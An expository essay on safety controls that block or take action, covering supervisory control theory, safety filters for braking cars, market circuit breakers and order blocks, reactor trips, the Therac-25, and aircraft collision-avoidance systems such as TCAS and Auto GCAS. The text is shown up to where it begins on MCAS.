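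Let L be the set of all event sequences that are physically possible and K the set of sequences the designer wants to permit. Write K̄ for the sequences in K together with all their opening parts, and Σᵤ for the set of uncontrollable events. A supervisor can keep the system to K without getting it stuck only if

K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄.

If an uncontrollable event could physically happen after a permitted beginning, adding that event must produce another permitted beginning. Otherwise, the system can leave the permitted set by a step that the supervisor cannot disable.

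*Invitation to Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Cai, 2024) gives the example of a rule that a printer must never break down. A working printer can always break down, so the rule fails the condition. A supervisor could enforce the rule only by never letting the printer start.

When a rule fails, the designer can look for a smaller set of sequences inside K that passes. Ramadge and Wonham prove that combining any two such sets gives another one, so there is always a single largest set. The supervisor that enforces this set is the least restrictive, because it disables an event only when it has to. An algorithm can compute this supervisor for systems with finitely many states, although sometimes it allows no events.

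The least restrictive supervisor often has to block well before the danger. Cai describes a warehouse robot that must never enter the area where people work. Traffic lights control some of its routes, but there is no light between one shelf area and the human area. Once the robot is in that shelf area, the supervisor cannot stop it from continuing into the human area, so it must turn the previous light red to keep the robot away from the shelves. The warehouse loses the use of those shelves even though the robot would harm nobody by entering the shelf area.

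In Ramadge and Wonham's factory example, two machines feed parts into a buffer and a third takes them out. The supervisor can refuse to let a machine start a part but cannot stop it from finishing one. To prevent an overflow, it refuses to let a feeding machine start when the parts already in progress will fill the remaining slots. Suppose the buffer has three slots, two of them full, and one feeding machine is working. The supervisor will not let the other one start, even though a slot is still empty. Staff who don't know the reason may take this for a false alarm and ask for an override.

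Several supervisors together can also deadlock a system. Suppose one check will not release a payment until the goods arrive, and another will not release the goods until the payment arrives. Each check works well alone, and together they break no safety property, but the trade never happens. Ramadge and Wonham call two sets of permitted sequences nonconflicting if every beginning they share can still lead to an ending they share. This condition rules out such deadlocks, but testing for it can take a great deal of computation. Wonham and colleagues note that ten machines with five states each have about ten million joint states. If one of the blockers is a learned model whose criteria nobody can write down, the designer cannot run this test and has to look for deadlocks by trial.

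### What a supervisor gains by forcing events

Reniers and Cai (2024), in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*, extend Ramadge and Wonham's theory by letting the supervisor force certain events, which then happen before anything else can. They point out that many real installations already force events, even though the theory behind them assumes a supervisor that can only disable them.

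Under their condition, a rule is enforceable if, after any permitted beginning, either every uncontrollable event that could come next is permitted or the supervisor can force a permitted event to pre-empt the forbidden ones. The first option is the earlier condition for a supervisor that can only disable events, so every rule such a supervisor can enforce remains enforceable, and others become so.

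In one of their examples, two machines work in a line, and the second must take each finished part before the first finishes another. A supervisor that can only disable actions has to keep the first machine idle while a part is waiting, because it cannot stop that machine from finishing once it has started. If the supervisor can also force the second machine to start, it can let the first begin work while that part waits, as long as the second is free. If it can force the second machine to finish as well, it can let the first begin even while the second is busy. In another example, the machines can break down, and the supervisor gains similar freedom by forcing the second machine to start or forcing its repair.

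Here, a supervisor that can only block has to refuse every step that might later call for action, so giving it the power to act leaves the first machine with more freedom. How much more in practice is less certain, because the model has no clock and assumes that a forced event always comes first. A real second machine might not start before the first one finishes.

With Schneider's monitors, which can only block, an extra veto can never break a safety property. Reniers and Cai show that it can once safety depends on a forced event. In their example, an uncontrollable event is about to cause a violation, and either of two forced events would pre-empt it. One restriction permits only the first forced event and another permits only the second. Either restriction would be safe alone, but together they permit neither event, and the violation happens. Similarly, a car with one safety system that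 forbids swerving and another that forbids hard braking could hit an obstacle that either manoeuvre would have avoided.

### A car that has to brake

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop (its speed squared divided by twice its braking rate, or 400/10). If there is a wall 80 metres ahead, braking can prevent a crash. But if the car's safety software can only refuse acceleration, and we ignore friction and air resistance, the car keeps its speed and hits the wall four seconds later, even if the software refuses every request to accelerate. As with the warehouse robot, refusal alone guarantees safety only before the car sets off.

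Control engineers solve this with a safety filter, which takes the action proposed by a driver or another program and changes it only as much as needed to keep the system safe. One common method uses a control barrier function, a quantity that stays at or above zero as long as the system can still avoid harm. For the car, it can be the spare distance s = d − v²/(2b), where d is the distance to the wall, v is the speed and b is the braking rate. If the car accelerates at a rate a, the spare distance changes at −v − va/b.

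The filter requires that the spare distance never shrink faster than γs, where γ is a number the designer chooses. Rearranging gives a limit on the acceleration:

a ≤ b(γs/v − 1).

If the driver's request is within the limit, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes the limit, which is the permitted value closest to the request. The table shows what happens at 20 m/s with γ set to 0.5 per second, when the driver asks to accelerate at 1 m/s².

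| Distance to wall | Spare distance | Highest acceleration allowed | Effect on the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 80 m | 5 m/s² | Passes unchanged |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 | Refused |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² | Replaced by braking at half strength |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | Replaced by full braking |

Software with only a veto could produce the first two results but not the last two. The same formula covers all four, and it does not mark where the filter goes from blocking the driver to driving the car itself. Because the filter can brake when nobody has proposed braking, the limits on how far a veto can steer outcomes do not apply to it.

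The rule of smallest change restrains the filter. A driver who is already braking at 3 m/s² when the car is 60 metres from the wall will not notice the filter. But how often it intervenes depends on γ. If a driver holds a steady 20 m/s, the filter begins to brake about 60 metres from the wall when γ is 1, and at 120 metres when γ is 0.25. An engineer who lowers γ gives the filter a larger share of the driving, although the filter's formal description stays the same.

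The guarantee also depends on the filter's figures being accurate. On a wet road that halves the braking rate, the car needs 80 metres to stop, and a filter still using 5 m/s² will brake too late. A filter that overestimates the stopping distance may brake hard unnecessarily with a lorry behind it.

### When stopping is enough

Blocking is enough only if the system can reach a safe state before harm occurs just by stopping. A press with its guard open meets this test, because it hurts nobody if it does not start. A moving car is safe once it stands still, but blocking further acceleration does not stop it in time. An aircraft in flight cannot stop at all. Reniers and Cai use landing as their example of an event that can be forced but not prevented, since every plane has to come down eventually. Some aircraft therefore carry systems that take over the controls.

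Designers can sometimes create a safe state that did not exist before. Many trains have brakes that apply when pressure is lost, so a signalling system can stop the train by withdrawing its permission to run. The system does not need the power to choose how hard to brake, because engineers made that choice when they built the brakes. This keeps the blocker's role narrow, but it works only where a single response, decided in advance, is safe in almost every situation. An automatic full stop is a poor choice, for example, when a train is in a burning tunnel.

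A safe state can also be safe for only a limited time. A bank's screen may be able to hold an urgent payment for an hour without harm, but not for a week. Like Schneider's monitor, the screen cannot stop time from passing, and a deadline for reviewing the alert helps only if someone has the power and the duty to act when it passes. The screen can remain a veto if the bank gives that duty to a person, but if the bank lets the software release the payment or pay another supplier instead, the software has gained initiative.

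## Do trading halts and order blocks keep to their role?

Stock markets close every evening, so trading can stop safely for at least a few hours. Exchanges can therefore simply halt trading, and US exchanges have had rules for halting the whole market since 1988. But traders can see a halt coming, and economists disagree about whether expecting a halt calms a falling market or speeds up the fall.

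### How US halts work now

The market-wide circuit breaker compares the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, with its previous day's close. The New York Stock Exchange's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) gives three thresholds.

| Fall in the index | When it applies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (Level 1) | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m. | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes |
| 13% (Level 2) | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m. | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes |
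| 20% (Level 3) | Any time | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

Levels 1 and 2 can each stop trading only once a day, so a market that reopens after a 7 percent fall will not stop again until it is down 13 percent. The exchanges adopted these thresholds as a pilot in 2012, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, made them permanent in its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022). The NYSE's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026) announced an industry-wide test for April 11, 2026.

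A trading halt does more than block trades, because it replaces continuous trading with an auction, but the prices still come from traders' orders. During the halt, traders can cancel their orders, change them or submit new ones for the auction that reopens each stock. The exchange cancels hidden orders and rejects orders that must execute at once. At the NYSE, a firm assigned to the stock may run the auction by hand. At its sister exchange NYSE Arca, software runs it within a price range. If no price in the range works, the software widens the range and tries again five minutes later.

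A plan called Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) sets price bands for single stocks. Software calculates a reference price, normally the average trade price over the past five minutes, and prevents trades too far above or below it. According to the LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), the band for stocks above $3 is currently 5 percent either way for large companies and heavily traded funds, and 10 percent for most others. Cheaper stocks have wider bands, and the bands for large companies double in the last 25 minutes of the day.

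If a large company's reference price is $25, its shares can trade within a band from $23.75 to $26.25. If the lowest asking price drops to $23.75, the stock enters a "limit state" for 15 seconds. If the orders at that price aren't executed or cancelled in that time, trading pauses for five minutes. In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, or about one pause for every nine limit states, so the band usually blocks some orders for a few seconds and trading continues.

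Because the reference price follows the market, the bands limit how fast a stock can fall but not how far. A large company's shares could lose 1 percent a minute and stay inside a 5 percent band, because the five-minute average would be falling too. After an hour they would be down about 45 percent without a pause. The market-wide breaker measures losses from the previous day's close, so a slow fall triggers it as a fast one does.

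### The magnet effect

A trader who has to sell today has a reason to hurry when a halt looks likely, because selling may soon be impossible. If many traders hurry, their sales push the price towards the threshold and trigger the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

The idea goes back to a 1994 model by Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, which is the starting point for *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues. The traders in the model need to trade for reasons unrelated to a share's value. They spread their trades over two periods when there is no circuit breaker, but when there is one, they move trades into the first period as the price nears the threshold. This makes the price more variable and a halt more likely.

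Expecting a halt makes traders sell more, whereas a proposer who expects a veto usually asks for less, as the school board did in Romer and Rosenthal's model. The circuit breaker doesn't screen individual trades, so no seller can avoid a halt by selling less, and each one gains by selling before the others.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modelled a whole market in which investors trade over time and know that a halt is possible. As the market approaches the threshold for a halt, volatility rises sharply, trading surges and large falls become more likely relative to large rises. The higher volatility in turn makes a halt more likely. Their market data support these predictions. In their analysis, the effect of a halt on investors depends on why people trade. It harms investors when they trade to share risks with one another, but it can benefit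 them overall when much of the trading is irrational speculation.

Earlier evidence was mixed, and most of it concerns price limits on single stocks because market-wide halts are rare. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) calls the evidence on price limits controversial and cites a study of the Tehran exchange in which institutional investors contributed more to the magnet effect than other investors did. If that result holds elsewhere, professional experience does not protect investors from the effect.

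### China's four days

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on January 1, 2016, after a crash in 2015 in which the main CSI 300 index lost 45 percent in three months. A 5 percent move in either direction would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move would end trading for the day.

On January 4, the first trading day, trading halted at 1:12 p.m. with the index down 5 percent. It resumed 15 minutes later, and by 1:33 p.m. the fall had reached 7 percent. On January 7, the index hit the first threshold at 9:42 a.m. and the second at 9:58 a.m., so the market was open for less than 15 minutes that day. Regulators suspended the breaker from January 8, after four trading days in which the stock market lost more than 10 percent.

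Jian and his co-authors compared those four days with the last ten trading days of 2015, using minute-by-minute prices of stock index futures, which are contracts to buy or sell the index at a later date. They looked for jumps, sudden moves too large to be ordinary volatility. In the main contract, they found 13 jumps in 2,700 minutes before the breaker (0.48 percent of minutes) and 10 in 624 minutes with it (1.60 percent). The average size of a jump rose from 0.08 to 0.21 percent.

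Jumps also became more likely as the index neared the threshold, even after Jian and colleagues allowed for volatility, recent returns and how easy it was to trade. In a control period when there was no breaker but the index moved far enough to have triggered one, distance from the same level made no significant difference. Traders' demand for immediate execution rose before the halts, but the supply of standing orders did not.

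Jian et al. also tested the chance of a further price fall and the level of ordinary volatility, and found no magnet effect in either. Both stayed about the same as the threshold approached. Chen et al. predict rising volatility, but the two results conflict less than they seem to, because Jian et al. used a volatility measure that leaves out jumps.

Ten jumps in four days is not much evidence, and December 2015 had been fairly calm. Jian and his co-authors say that no major economic news came out during the four days, but China's currency was falling that week. The control period is their best evidence that the breaker itself played a part.

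### The four American halts of March 2020

The US market-wide circuit breaker halted trading four times as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The times below come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges and trading firms wrote at the SEC's request.

| Date in 2020 | Index crossed −7% | Index at the close |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
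| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

The index never reached the second threshold. The working group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Its members had designed, operated or traded under the circuit breaker, so they knew it well and had reasons to defend it.

*New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* summarises a more detailed study by the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body. The study compared trading before and after each halt in stocks just inside and just outside the S&P 500. On average, returns stabilised, selling pressure eased and prices carried more information once trading resumed. Traders also tended to trade less aggressively just before a halt, which is the opposite of a magnet effect. However, the firms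 and traders who stand ready to buy and sell were more reluctant to do so after a market-wide halt than after a halt in one stock.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in an unaffected group. It found that the halts made prices more volatile immediately after reopening. They also widened the spread between the best buying and selling prices, which is a cost of trading. But the halts increased trading volume, particularly purchases of the stocks that had fallen most. The paper concluded that the halts helped to stabilise the market despite making trading conditions worse at first.

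### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different periods. The magnet effect concerns the minutes before a halt, while most of the favorable findings from March 2020 concern the period after one. A circuit breaker could speed up a fall in prices and still leave the market calmer when it reopens.

The US halts also gave little chance to observe a magnet effect. Three came within six minutes of the opening, so sellers had no time to watch the market approach the threshold during normal trading hours. One of these, on March 16, came after one second, before most S&P 500 stocks had begun to trade. The market slid towards the threshold for hours only on March 18, so the American evidence against a magnet effect rests heavily on that day.

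The two breakers also differed in what followed the first halt, which matters for the theory. In China, the market had to fall only another 2 percentage points before trading ended for the day. In the US, it had to fall another 6 points to trigger a second halt, which would last only 15 minutes. Investors in China therefore had far more reason than those in the US to sell as soon as trading resumed, because they might otherwise be unable to sell until the next day.

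Comparing trading before and after a halt is not enough to show the halt's effect, because very high volatility often subsides on its own. Difference-in-differences solves this only if the halted stocks would have moved in the same way as the comparison group without the halt. Such a group is hard to find when a halt stops every US stock at once, so researchers have to rely on other days or other markets.

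The studies indicate that a magnet effect is likely where thresholds are close together and the second halt is long, but they do not show that the current US breaker produces one. The evidence that US halts calm markets is encouraging, but it comes largely from people with a stake in the conclusion, and the difference-in-differences study also found drawbacks.

### Halts that hide prices from other markets

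A halt also removes a price that other traders rely on, which can matter a lot for exchange-traded funds (ETFs). An ETF holds a basket of shares, and its own shares trade like a stock. Market makers, the firms that continually offer to buy and sell, keep the ETF's price close to the value of the basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. To do this, they need to know what the shares in the basket are worth.

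On August 24, 2015, many of those prices were missing. Markets fell sharply at the opening, and the NYSE opened many of its stocks late because it used a partly manual process on volatile days. By 9:35 a.m., only 38 percent of the S&P 500 companies listed there had begun trading, according to the SEC staff summary reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. Many market makers stopped trading ETFs against their baskets because they could not value the baskets or protect themselves against losses, according to another analysis republished by Hedge Fund Alpha.

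ETF prices then fell far enough to trigger halts of their own. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 halts that day, 1,058 of them in just 327 exchange-traded products, a category made up mostly of ETFs. About 80 percent of exchange-traded products had no halts. SEC staff also blamed orders to sell at any available price, according to Financial Advisor.

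Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that funds whose prices normally moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times more likely to pause than those that followed it least. Investors are likely to sell these funds when they want to get out of the whole market quickly. Regulators had designed the price bands for trouble in single securities, such as a mistyped order, but that morning the bands stopped trading in funds that represented the entire market. Of the 231 funds in the sample that paused, 180 first did so in the opening 15 minutes, even though the rules then in force doubled the width of the bands during that period.

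The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) gives spreads for three funds that track the S&P 500. Trading in the iShares fund halted twice, and between the halts its spread rose to more than 250 times the normal level. Spreads on the SPDR and Vanguard funds, which held nearly the same shares, were about six times normal.

Cornerstone Research, a consultancy working for the SEC, also looked at options, which are contracts to buy or sell a fund's shares at a fixed price. Options trading stops when the underlying fund halts. But options on funds that halted also went longer without firm prices while those funds were trading, so the disruption lasted beyond the halts.

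These figures do not prove that halts caused the disruption. Cornerstone described its work as exploratory, and a fund in trouble is more likely both to halt and to have poor prices. The SPDR fund never halted, yet the average spread on its options widened from 33 cents to $4.22. Share prices were missing before the halts, which probably made that morning's disruption worse for some funds.

The delayed openings also kept current prices out of the index that triggers the market-wide breaker, which halts trading after a 7 percent fall. That index, the official S&P 500, used Friday's closing price for every stock that had not yet opened on its main exchange, so it never showed a fall of more than 5.2 percent. The SPDR fund, which tracks the index, was down 7.8 percent at its lowest. Calculated from live prices, the fund's holdings were down 8 percent, enough to trigger the halt.

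Something similar happened before three of the March 2020 halts. S&P 500 futures fell overnight to their 5 percent limit and could not trade below it, so investors could not tell how much lower the market would open. CME, the exchange that runs those futures, later widened the limit to 7 percent. It also agreed that after a market-wide halt, futures would reopen five minutes before shares, so that share traders would have a price to go by.

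### Blocks on single orders

Brokers' pre-trade controls work more like a payment screen, because they check each order separately. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers that connect to an exchange to automatically block orders that exceed set credit limits or look like mistakes.

On August 1, 2012, a faulty software update at Knight Capital, one of the largest US share dealers, reactivated old code on one of its servers. In about 45 minutes, the system sent millions of orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any automatic control, so the limit could not stop the orders. Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, and nobody acted on them. The SEC fined Knight $12 million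 in 2013, in its first case under the market access rule.

A mistake at Citigroup in London tested hard and soft stops on the same set of orders. On May 2, 2022, a trader who wanted to sell $58 million of European shares typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field, creating a basket of orders worth $444 billion. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the bank's systems handled the basket.

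| What happened to the orders | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered the basket by mistake | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | $248bn |
| Trader overrode the soft warnings and sent them on | 291 | $196bn |
| Trading system did not accept them | 7 | $7bn |
| Trading system suspended them after selling began | 242 | $163bn |
| No control stopped them before the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |

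Of the two kinds of block, only the hard ones stopped any orders, and they stopped every order that reached their limits. The comparison slightly favors them because they had the most obvious mistakes to catch. The hard block on value applied only to single orders above $2 billion, while the equivalent soft warning started at $50 million. But the orders the trader released were still worth more than 3,000 times the intended sale.

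The warnings were easy to miss. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that the trader received 711 alerts in a single window, 65 of them for hard blocks. The window showed 18 lines at a time, and the trader could dismiss every soft warning with one click, without scrolling. One warning was about the total size of the basket, but it gave no figure because market data was missing. The next window showed the total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

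Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed and cancelled the rest about 14 minutes later. European share prices fell briefly, one broad index by just over 4 percent, and the bank lost $48 million. The sales might have been far larger if the trader had not chosen a method that splits each order into small pieces and sells them over the day. The UK regulators fined the bank a total of £61.6 million.

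A hard limit on the total value of a basket would have cancelled the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, but the bank had not extended it to London. It added a $4 billion limit there eleven days after the mistake. A basket worth fifty times what the trader intended would still pass that limit, although the bank also lowered the hard limit on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million.

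Another control in Citigroup's trading system suspended orders in any stock whose price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020 staff raised the trigger from 5 to 15 percent because the pandemic had made prices volatile. Nobody reviewed the setting again until after the 2022 mistake, during which the control suspended only 8 orders. The control had drifted towards irrelevance because a temporary change let more orders through for two years.

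An earlier case at the same bank shows how a correct refusal can lead to harm when staff resubmit an order. In May 2018, a client wanted to move 3.5 million shares to Citigroup from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell that number of shares at the closing price. According to the PRA, the exchange refused both orders because each exceeded its limit of €20 million per order. Staff noticed only the refused purchase. They split it in two and resubmitted it, and the first part, for 2 million shares at any price, went through before the closing auction ended.

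The sale did not go through, so Citigroup bought shares without selling any and pushed up the price. It lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. The exchange had applied its limit correctly to each order, but its rule did not account for the link between the two orders. Citigroup later changed its software to keep orders within each exchange's limits. Orders now reach the exchange already adjusted to fit those limits, and fewer refusals appear in the record.

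### Who can move the threshold

None of these systems has begun to initiate trades. A halt still does not choose what anyone buys, and a broker's hard block still does not replace a bad order with a better one. Their influence comes from how people respond, for example by selling early or splitting orders. Chinese authorities withdrew their trading halt within a week because they thought it was making the market worse.

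The US halts have stayed narrow partly because changing them is slow and public. In 2024, the SEC rejected the exchanges' proposal to amend the LULD Plan by moving nearly all exchange-traded products into the group with the tightest price bands. At Citigroup, by contrast, one desk could triple a threshold without anyone outside the bank knowing. Trading pauses rose by 22.5 percent in 2025 although the rules for price bands did not change substantially, so more frequent stops need not mean that a blocker has taken on a larger role.

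The next planned extension also went through the public process. In its May 2026 report, the LULD Operating Committee said it would soon propose price bands for the hours from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., because exchanges were due to start overnight trading in December 2026.

All US thresholds are simple percentages, so a trader can work out exactly how far away a halt is. That knowledge produces a magnet effect, which a trigger learned by a model might weaken by hiding the threshold. But traders would try to guess what the model reacts to. If it reacted to heavy selling, a rush to sell before an expected halt could trigger the halt at a price where a fixed rule would have let trading continue. Retraining could also move the trigger in ways that no percentage in a public filing would show, so regulators would need to review each new version of the model to keep the control they now have over a threshold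 change from 5 to 10 percent.

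## Do safety interlocks in machines and hospitals only block?

Most factory machines, like stock markets, can stop safely, and their interlocks have mostly kept to blocking for decades. An aircraft in flight cannot stop safely, so engineers have given its protection systems more and more power to fly it. In hospitals, refusing a drug can harm a patient, as can giving the wrong one. Doctors can therefore override most blocks on prescriptions, and they dismiss the great majority of them.

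### How a trip system works

A trip system shuts a plant down when a measurement passes a fixed limit. In a typical pressurised-water reactor, it monitors quantities such as temperature, pressure and the rate of the nuclear reaction. Electromagnetic devices hold the control rods above the core, and a trip cuts the current to these devices so that the rods fall in and stop the chain reaction. A loss of power also drops the rods, so many faults shut the reactor down instead of leaving it unprotected.

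Engineers keep the trip system separate from the control system that runs the plant from minute to minute. If both relied on the same computer, one fault could push the plant towards danger and disable the protection at the same time. Separation also limits the trip system to shutting the plant down, leaving the control system to adjust pumps and valves. The trip system still has some influence on normal running, because operators keep the plant a little below the limit to avoid trips.

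A trip system may go years without a real emergency, so a part can fail without anyone noticing. Staff look for such failures with proof tests, in which they simulate the dangerous condition and check the response. Suppose a sensor fails silently once in 50 years on average and staff test it once a year. Each failure goes undetected for half a year on average, so the sensor is not working about 1 percent of the time. Testing every two years would double that.

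Many plants therefore use three channels, each with its own sensor and electronics, and trip when any two agree. If each channel independently misses a danger with probability p, the vote misses it when at least two channels do, which has probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

For p = 0.01 this comes to 0.000298, or about 0.03 percent. The same formula gives the chance of a false trip. The table compares this arrangement with simpler ones, assuming each channel misses 1 percent of dangers and gives a false signal on 1 percent of safe occasions.

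| Arrangement | Dangers missed | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two channels can trip | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Both of two channels must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two of three channels must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Voting helps much less if the channels fail together. If a tenth of each channel's misses come from a shared cause, such as a technician calibrating all three wrongly, the vote misses about 0.12 percent of dangers, four times as many as if the channels failed independently. Three copies of one learned model would be an extreme case because they would all make the same mistakes. Three different models would do better only to the extent that their mistakes differ.

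Stopping the chain reaction alone doesn't make a reactor safe. Radioactive decay keeps producing heat, about 7 percent of full power at first and more than 1 percent an hour later, and without cooling it can melt the fuel. Reactors therefore also have protection systems that start pumps and open valves. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the operating reactors shut down as designed when the earthquake struck, but three of them melted down after the tsunami knocked out the power for cooling. At Three Mile Island in 1979, emergency pumps started automatically, but operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the flow.

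### Bypasses

Staff have to take a channel out of service to repair it. In a well-run plant, an authorised person approves this override for a limited time, a log records the reason, and an indicator in the control room shows that the channel is out.

If the plant treats the missing channel as reporting no danger, both remaining channels must trip to shut the plant down, and the share of dangers missed rises from 0.03 percent to about 2 percent. If the plant treats it as already tripped, either remaining channel can cause a shutdown, so very few dangers are missed but there are more false trips. Nuclear plants commonly choose the second option for a channel that stays out of service.

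On ordinary machines, bypasses are often informal. German accident insurers estimated in 2006 that people had bypassed more than a third of the protective devices on metalworking machines, either permanently or temporarily. An operator may need to watch a tool closely while setting up a job, which is impossible if the machine stops whenever the guard opens. The operator can bypass the interlock by putting a magnet or tape over the switch, but the machine's documents still list the interlock as working.

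### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between 1985 and 1987, it gave massive overdoses to at least six patients, several of whom died.

The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a metal target, which a turntable moved into the beam's path. This beam was about a hundred times stronger than the one used for electron treatment, and could kill a patient if the target was not in place. Earlier models had hardware interlocks that cut off the beam if the target was missing, whatever the computer did. The manufacturer left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on the same software that ran the treatment.

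At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, the operator of a radiation therapy machine entered the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software did not fully register a correction made during that time. The machine fired the strong beam meant for X-rays with no target in the way. It then stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a reading that suggested the patient had received too little radiation. The operator pressed the P key to proceed, and the patient received a second overdose.

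Such stops were common, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 on some days. Almost all were harmless and could be cleared with a single key, so operators had learned to treat them as a nuisance.

The older Therac-20 had the same programming error as the Therac-25. At one teaching hospital, students who made many typing mistakes kept blowing the Therac-20's fuses, but its hardware interlocks prevented any overdose. The comparison is unusually clear for accident evidence because both machines had the same error, but only the Therac-20 had independent interlocks.

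Correcting that error did not make the software safe. A counter that returned to zero on every 256th pass caused an accident in Yakima, Washington, in 1987. Whenever the counter was at zero, the program skipped its check of the turntable's position. The manufacturer eventually added hardware interlocks that worked independently of the software.

### From warnings to manoeuvres

In the 1970s, airliners began to carry ground proximity warning systems, which alert the pilot to rising terrain or a dangerous descent. TCAS, which airlines adopted widely in the 1990s to prevent mid-air collisions, also gives instructions. It first alerts the pilot to nearby aircraft, and if one keeps closing in, it tells the pilot to climb or descend. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that the crews get opposite instructions.

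When two aircraft approached each other over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, directed one crew to climb while an air traffic controller told them to descend. That crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people. International rules now explicitly require pilots to follow TCAS when a controller contradicts it. The system's authority over pilots grew through a public rule change, not through drift.

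Airbus then let the autopilot fly the TCAS instruction, first on the A380 in 2009. The pilot can still disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand. Each of these steps gave the system more power because an aircraft cannot avoid a collision by stopping.

ACAS X, a newer family of systems, replaces much of the handwritten logic in TCAS with a table of scores for each possible instruction. Engineers computed the table in advance by optimising over a probabilistic model of how aircraft move. It resembles a learned system in that nobody wrote its decisions line by line. But the table does not change in service, so regulators could have a particular version tested against very large numbers of simulated encounters before approving it.

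### A system that takes the controls and returns them

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious after a hard turn. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes caused 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths. Warnings help only pilots who can respond, so the US Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16s in 2014.

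The software predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an article in the Air Force's magazine, the software prompts the pilot if a crash looks likely. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls into a climb at five times the force of gravity and then hands control back. In one case, a student lost consciousness in a turn, and the jet fell from an altitude of more than three miles to under 4,400 feet before the system recovered it. In a recovery described by Lockheed Martin, a student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled up harder, so pilots can add to the system's response. They can also override it.

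The designers gave first priority to doing no harm, second to not interfering with the pilot, and third to preventing collisions. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which documents an open-source version for other aircraft, explains why preventing collisions comes last. If the software cannot verify its sensor readings, it does nothing, because a mistaken manoeuvre could cause a crash. It also waits until a collision is imminent, because pilots switch off systems that keep interfering. Lyons, Ho and colleagues likewise found that test pilots' trust in Auto GCAS depended on it rarely activating without need.

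Auto GCAS has a very good record. Shapiro reports that testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure before the system entered service. Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* reports that it also saved three F-22s. The FAA VAIL Project says that F-16s equipped with the system had no crashes of this kind in more than eight years. Most of these figures come from the system's developers and supporters, but a count of saves is easier to trust here than in most fields because an unconscious pilot seconds from the ground would almost certainly have died.

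Auto GCAS can act on its own initiative, so it isn't veto-only. Its designers limited that initiative to one trigger and one manoeuvre, and it returns control within seconds. These limits are harder to keep on aircraft that climb less well. The FAA VAIL Project explains that slower aircraft need at least three escape manoeuvres (straight up or climbing to either side), and the software has to choose between them.

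In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) propose a way to certify the system for small civil aircraft. They argue that crashes into terrain remain too frequent even in aircraft with terrain warnings. An experimental version rarely activated without need in 53 flights, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. They want the system to be functionally independent of the autopilot that carries out its commands, much as a reactor's trip system is separate from its controls.

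### MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX also had a system that took control in certain conditions, but with far weaker limits. The aircraft's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when it was already high. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) countered this by moving the horizontal tail to push the nose down, so that the aircraft would handle like the earlier models.

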